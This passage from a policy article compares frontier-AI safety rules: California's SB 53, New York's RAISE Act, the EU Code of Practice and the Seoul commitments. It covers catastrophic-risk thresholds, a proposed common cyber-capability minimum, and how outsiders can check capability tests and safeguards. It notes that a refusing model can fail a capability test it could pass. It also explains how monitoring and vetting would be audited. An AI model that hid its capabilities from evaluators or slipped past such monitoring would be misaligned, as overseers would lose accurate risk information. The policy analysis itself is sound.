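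Unfortunately, a company with a precise framework is easier to sue than one with a vague framework. A company can easily break a promise to stop if a model scores above 31% on a particular test, but almost nothing it does would break a promise to consider all relevant evidence. California also lets a developer publish a material change to its framework, and the reasons for it, up to 30 days after making the change. A company could relax a threshold, release a model the next day, and publish the change four weeks later, although the summary of its risk assessment might reveal the change sooner.

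The law deals more directly with dishonest estimates. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, so an analyst whose manager demanded a lower figure could report it there. But the good-faith exception probably covers a company that honestly prefers the lowest of five estimates, which may be a more common problem than dishonesty.

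New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

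New York's amending bill uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and also lets companies choose their own thresholds, but it is stricter about reporting and penalties. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. Developers will pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to run the system. The department has broad power to make rules, and from 2028 the office can recommend changes to the law every year, but neither is instructed to set a limit on risk.

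| Rule | What the company has to produce | What it decides for itself | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | A threshold of any kind that people can assess | The kind of threshold and its level | Voluntary since May 2024 |
| EU Code of Practice | Capability tiers, plus a risk estimate in words or numbers | The tiers and the acceptable level of risk | Optional way to meet binding duties, which began in August 2025 |
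| California's SB 53 | A framework with capability thresholds, plus summaries of risk assessments | The thresholds and what follows from crossing them | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Both state laws also face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported that President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

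### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

The two state laws define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. These figures set the severity of the harm that developers must consider, but not the probability at which they must stop.

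The British nuclear limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents that kill 100 or more people specifies both a probability and a severity, while California and New York specify only a severity. "Material" presumably excludes far-fetched risks, but a developer could reasonably read it as 1 in 100 or as 1 in a million. Lawmakers have not chosen a number, which is the controversial part of setting a limit.

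The definition does settle some of the other value choices. It treats 51 serious injuries, 51 deaths and 51,000 deaths alike. Its two figures equate a casualty with about $20 million of property damage, though lawmakers may never have intended that equivalence. It doesn't count a fall in share prices as damage.

A cyber attack counts as a catastrophe under the legal definition only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. If a gang directed a model through an attack on a hospital network and killed 60 people, the attack would not meet the definition. Much of the harm in the cyber calculation by Anterola and colleagues would fall outside it for the same reason, even if a single attack were large enough.

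Lawmakers chose a better baseline. A developer can disregard the risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source is not another AI model of the same general kind. A developer therefore can't excuse the information its model gives out on the grounds that competitors' equally dangerous models give it out too.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology has to advise every year on whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The department doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

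### A common minimum

If each company picks its own thresholds, a strict company can lose business to a lax one. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic calling safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind writes that its framework protects society only if other developers provide similar protection. The companies' frameworks still differ a lot. A METR survey that Anterola and colleagues cite found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies, and conditions for halting development in eight.

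OpenAI classed GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as High for cyber attacks, which led it to add safeguards and start a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released the same month, did better on a practice network used to test both models, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber rule, so any restriction on the model was Anthropic's own choice.

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum for every company, though each could be stricter. For cyber attacks, the minimum has several levels, and a model reaches the lowest by completing a single attack on AISI's practice network. Higher levels cover finding unknown flaws without help and breaking into well-defended targets from start to finish. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have reached the lowest level and triggered stronger safeguards. Several more models have completed the network since then, so the higher levels now matter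 more, but they still need agreed tests.

Outsiders can already check part of this. An independent laboratory can run a standard test, with a fixed budget and number of attempts, and publish the result. It still needs the developer's cooperation, because a model that refuses to attack anything will fail the test even if it is capable of the attack. The EU Code helps because signatories generally have to give some independent evaluators free access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, and may not punish those evaluators for publishing their findings.

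Safeguards are much harder to check from outside. An auditor would need to know how often the company's vetting and monitoring fail, how well the company protects the model's weights, and whether banned users can get access through someone else. For example, confirming that vetting lets in fewer than one impostor in a thousand would take about 3,000 fake applications, all of them rejected. Submitting them would require the company's permission or the legal power to compel its cooperation.

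Nobody has the authority to enforce a common minimum. California's attorney general can act against a company that breaks its own framework, but not against one whose framework is weaker than its competitors'. The EU comes closer, since the AI Office receives unredacted frameworks and the Commission can demand access to models. But each company defines its own tiers under the Code, so the Commission has no common minimum to apply. Anterola and colleagues think a future version of the Code, or a successor to SB 53, could set one. Lawmakers would have to add the minimum itself, a power to compel audits, and consequences for companies that make unsupported claims about their safeguards.

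They could do this without agreeing on an acceptable probability of disaster, because the minimum depends only on whether a model has done a particular thing. That makes it easier to enforce than a risk limit. However, it would specify only when a company should strengthen its safeguards, not how much risk could remain afterwards.

### Could a safety case make things worse?

Some critics think that requiring safety cases would do harm, because an official-looking argument, like the one for the Nimrod aircraft, can reassure people who ought to be worried. A team whose job is to argue that a model is safe may also gradually stop looking for reasons why it isn't. If a regulator accepts the argument, the company can cite that acceptance in its defence after an accident.

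The usual reply is that companies will release models anyway, and an explicit argument at least lets reviewers see what to challenge. Writing one can also expose problems that tests alone would miss. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations. A developer who tests it on 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing this, but it would happen about 1,000 times in a billion real conversations. A developer who has to explain why good test results imply safe use is more likely to notice this gap than one who only reports the results.

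That reply works only if someone independent reads the argument and can reject it. Where nobody can, a report on the risks would be more honest, because its writers could describe the dangers without having to conclude the model is safe. Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to such a report, and SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments.

Of these rules, the EU Code comes closest to requiring a safety case, because companies must submit a report that justifies in detail why the risk is acceptable. They must attach random samples of what the model did in each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more, which helps guard against reports that merely reassure. But the company itself decides whether its justification is good enough to proceed, so submitting a report doesn't mean that anyone else has accepted the argument.
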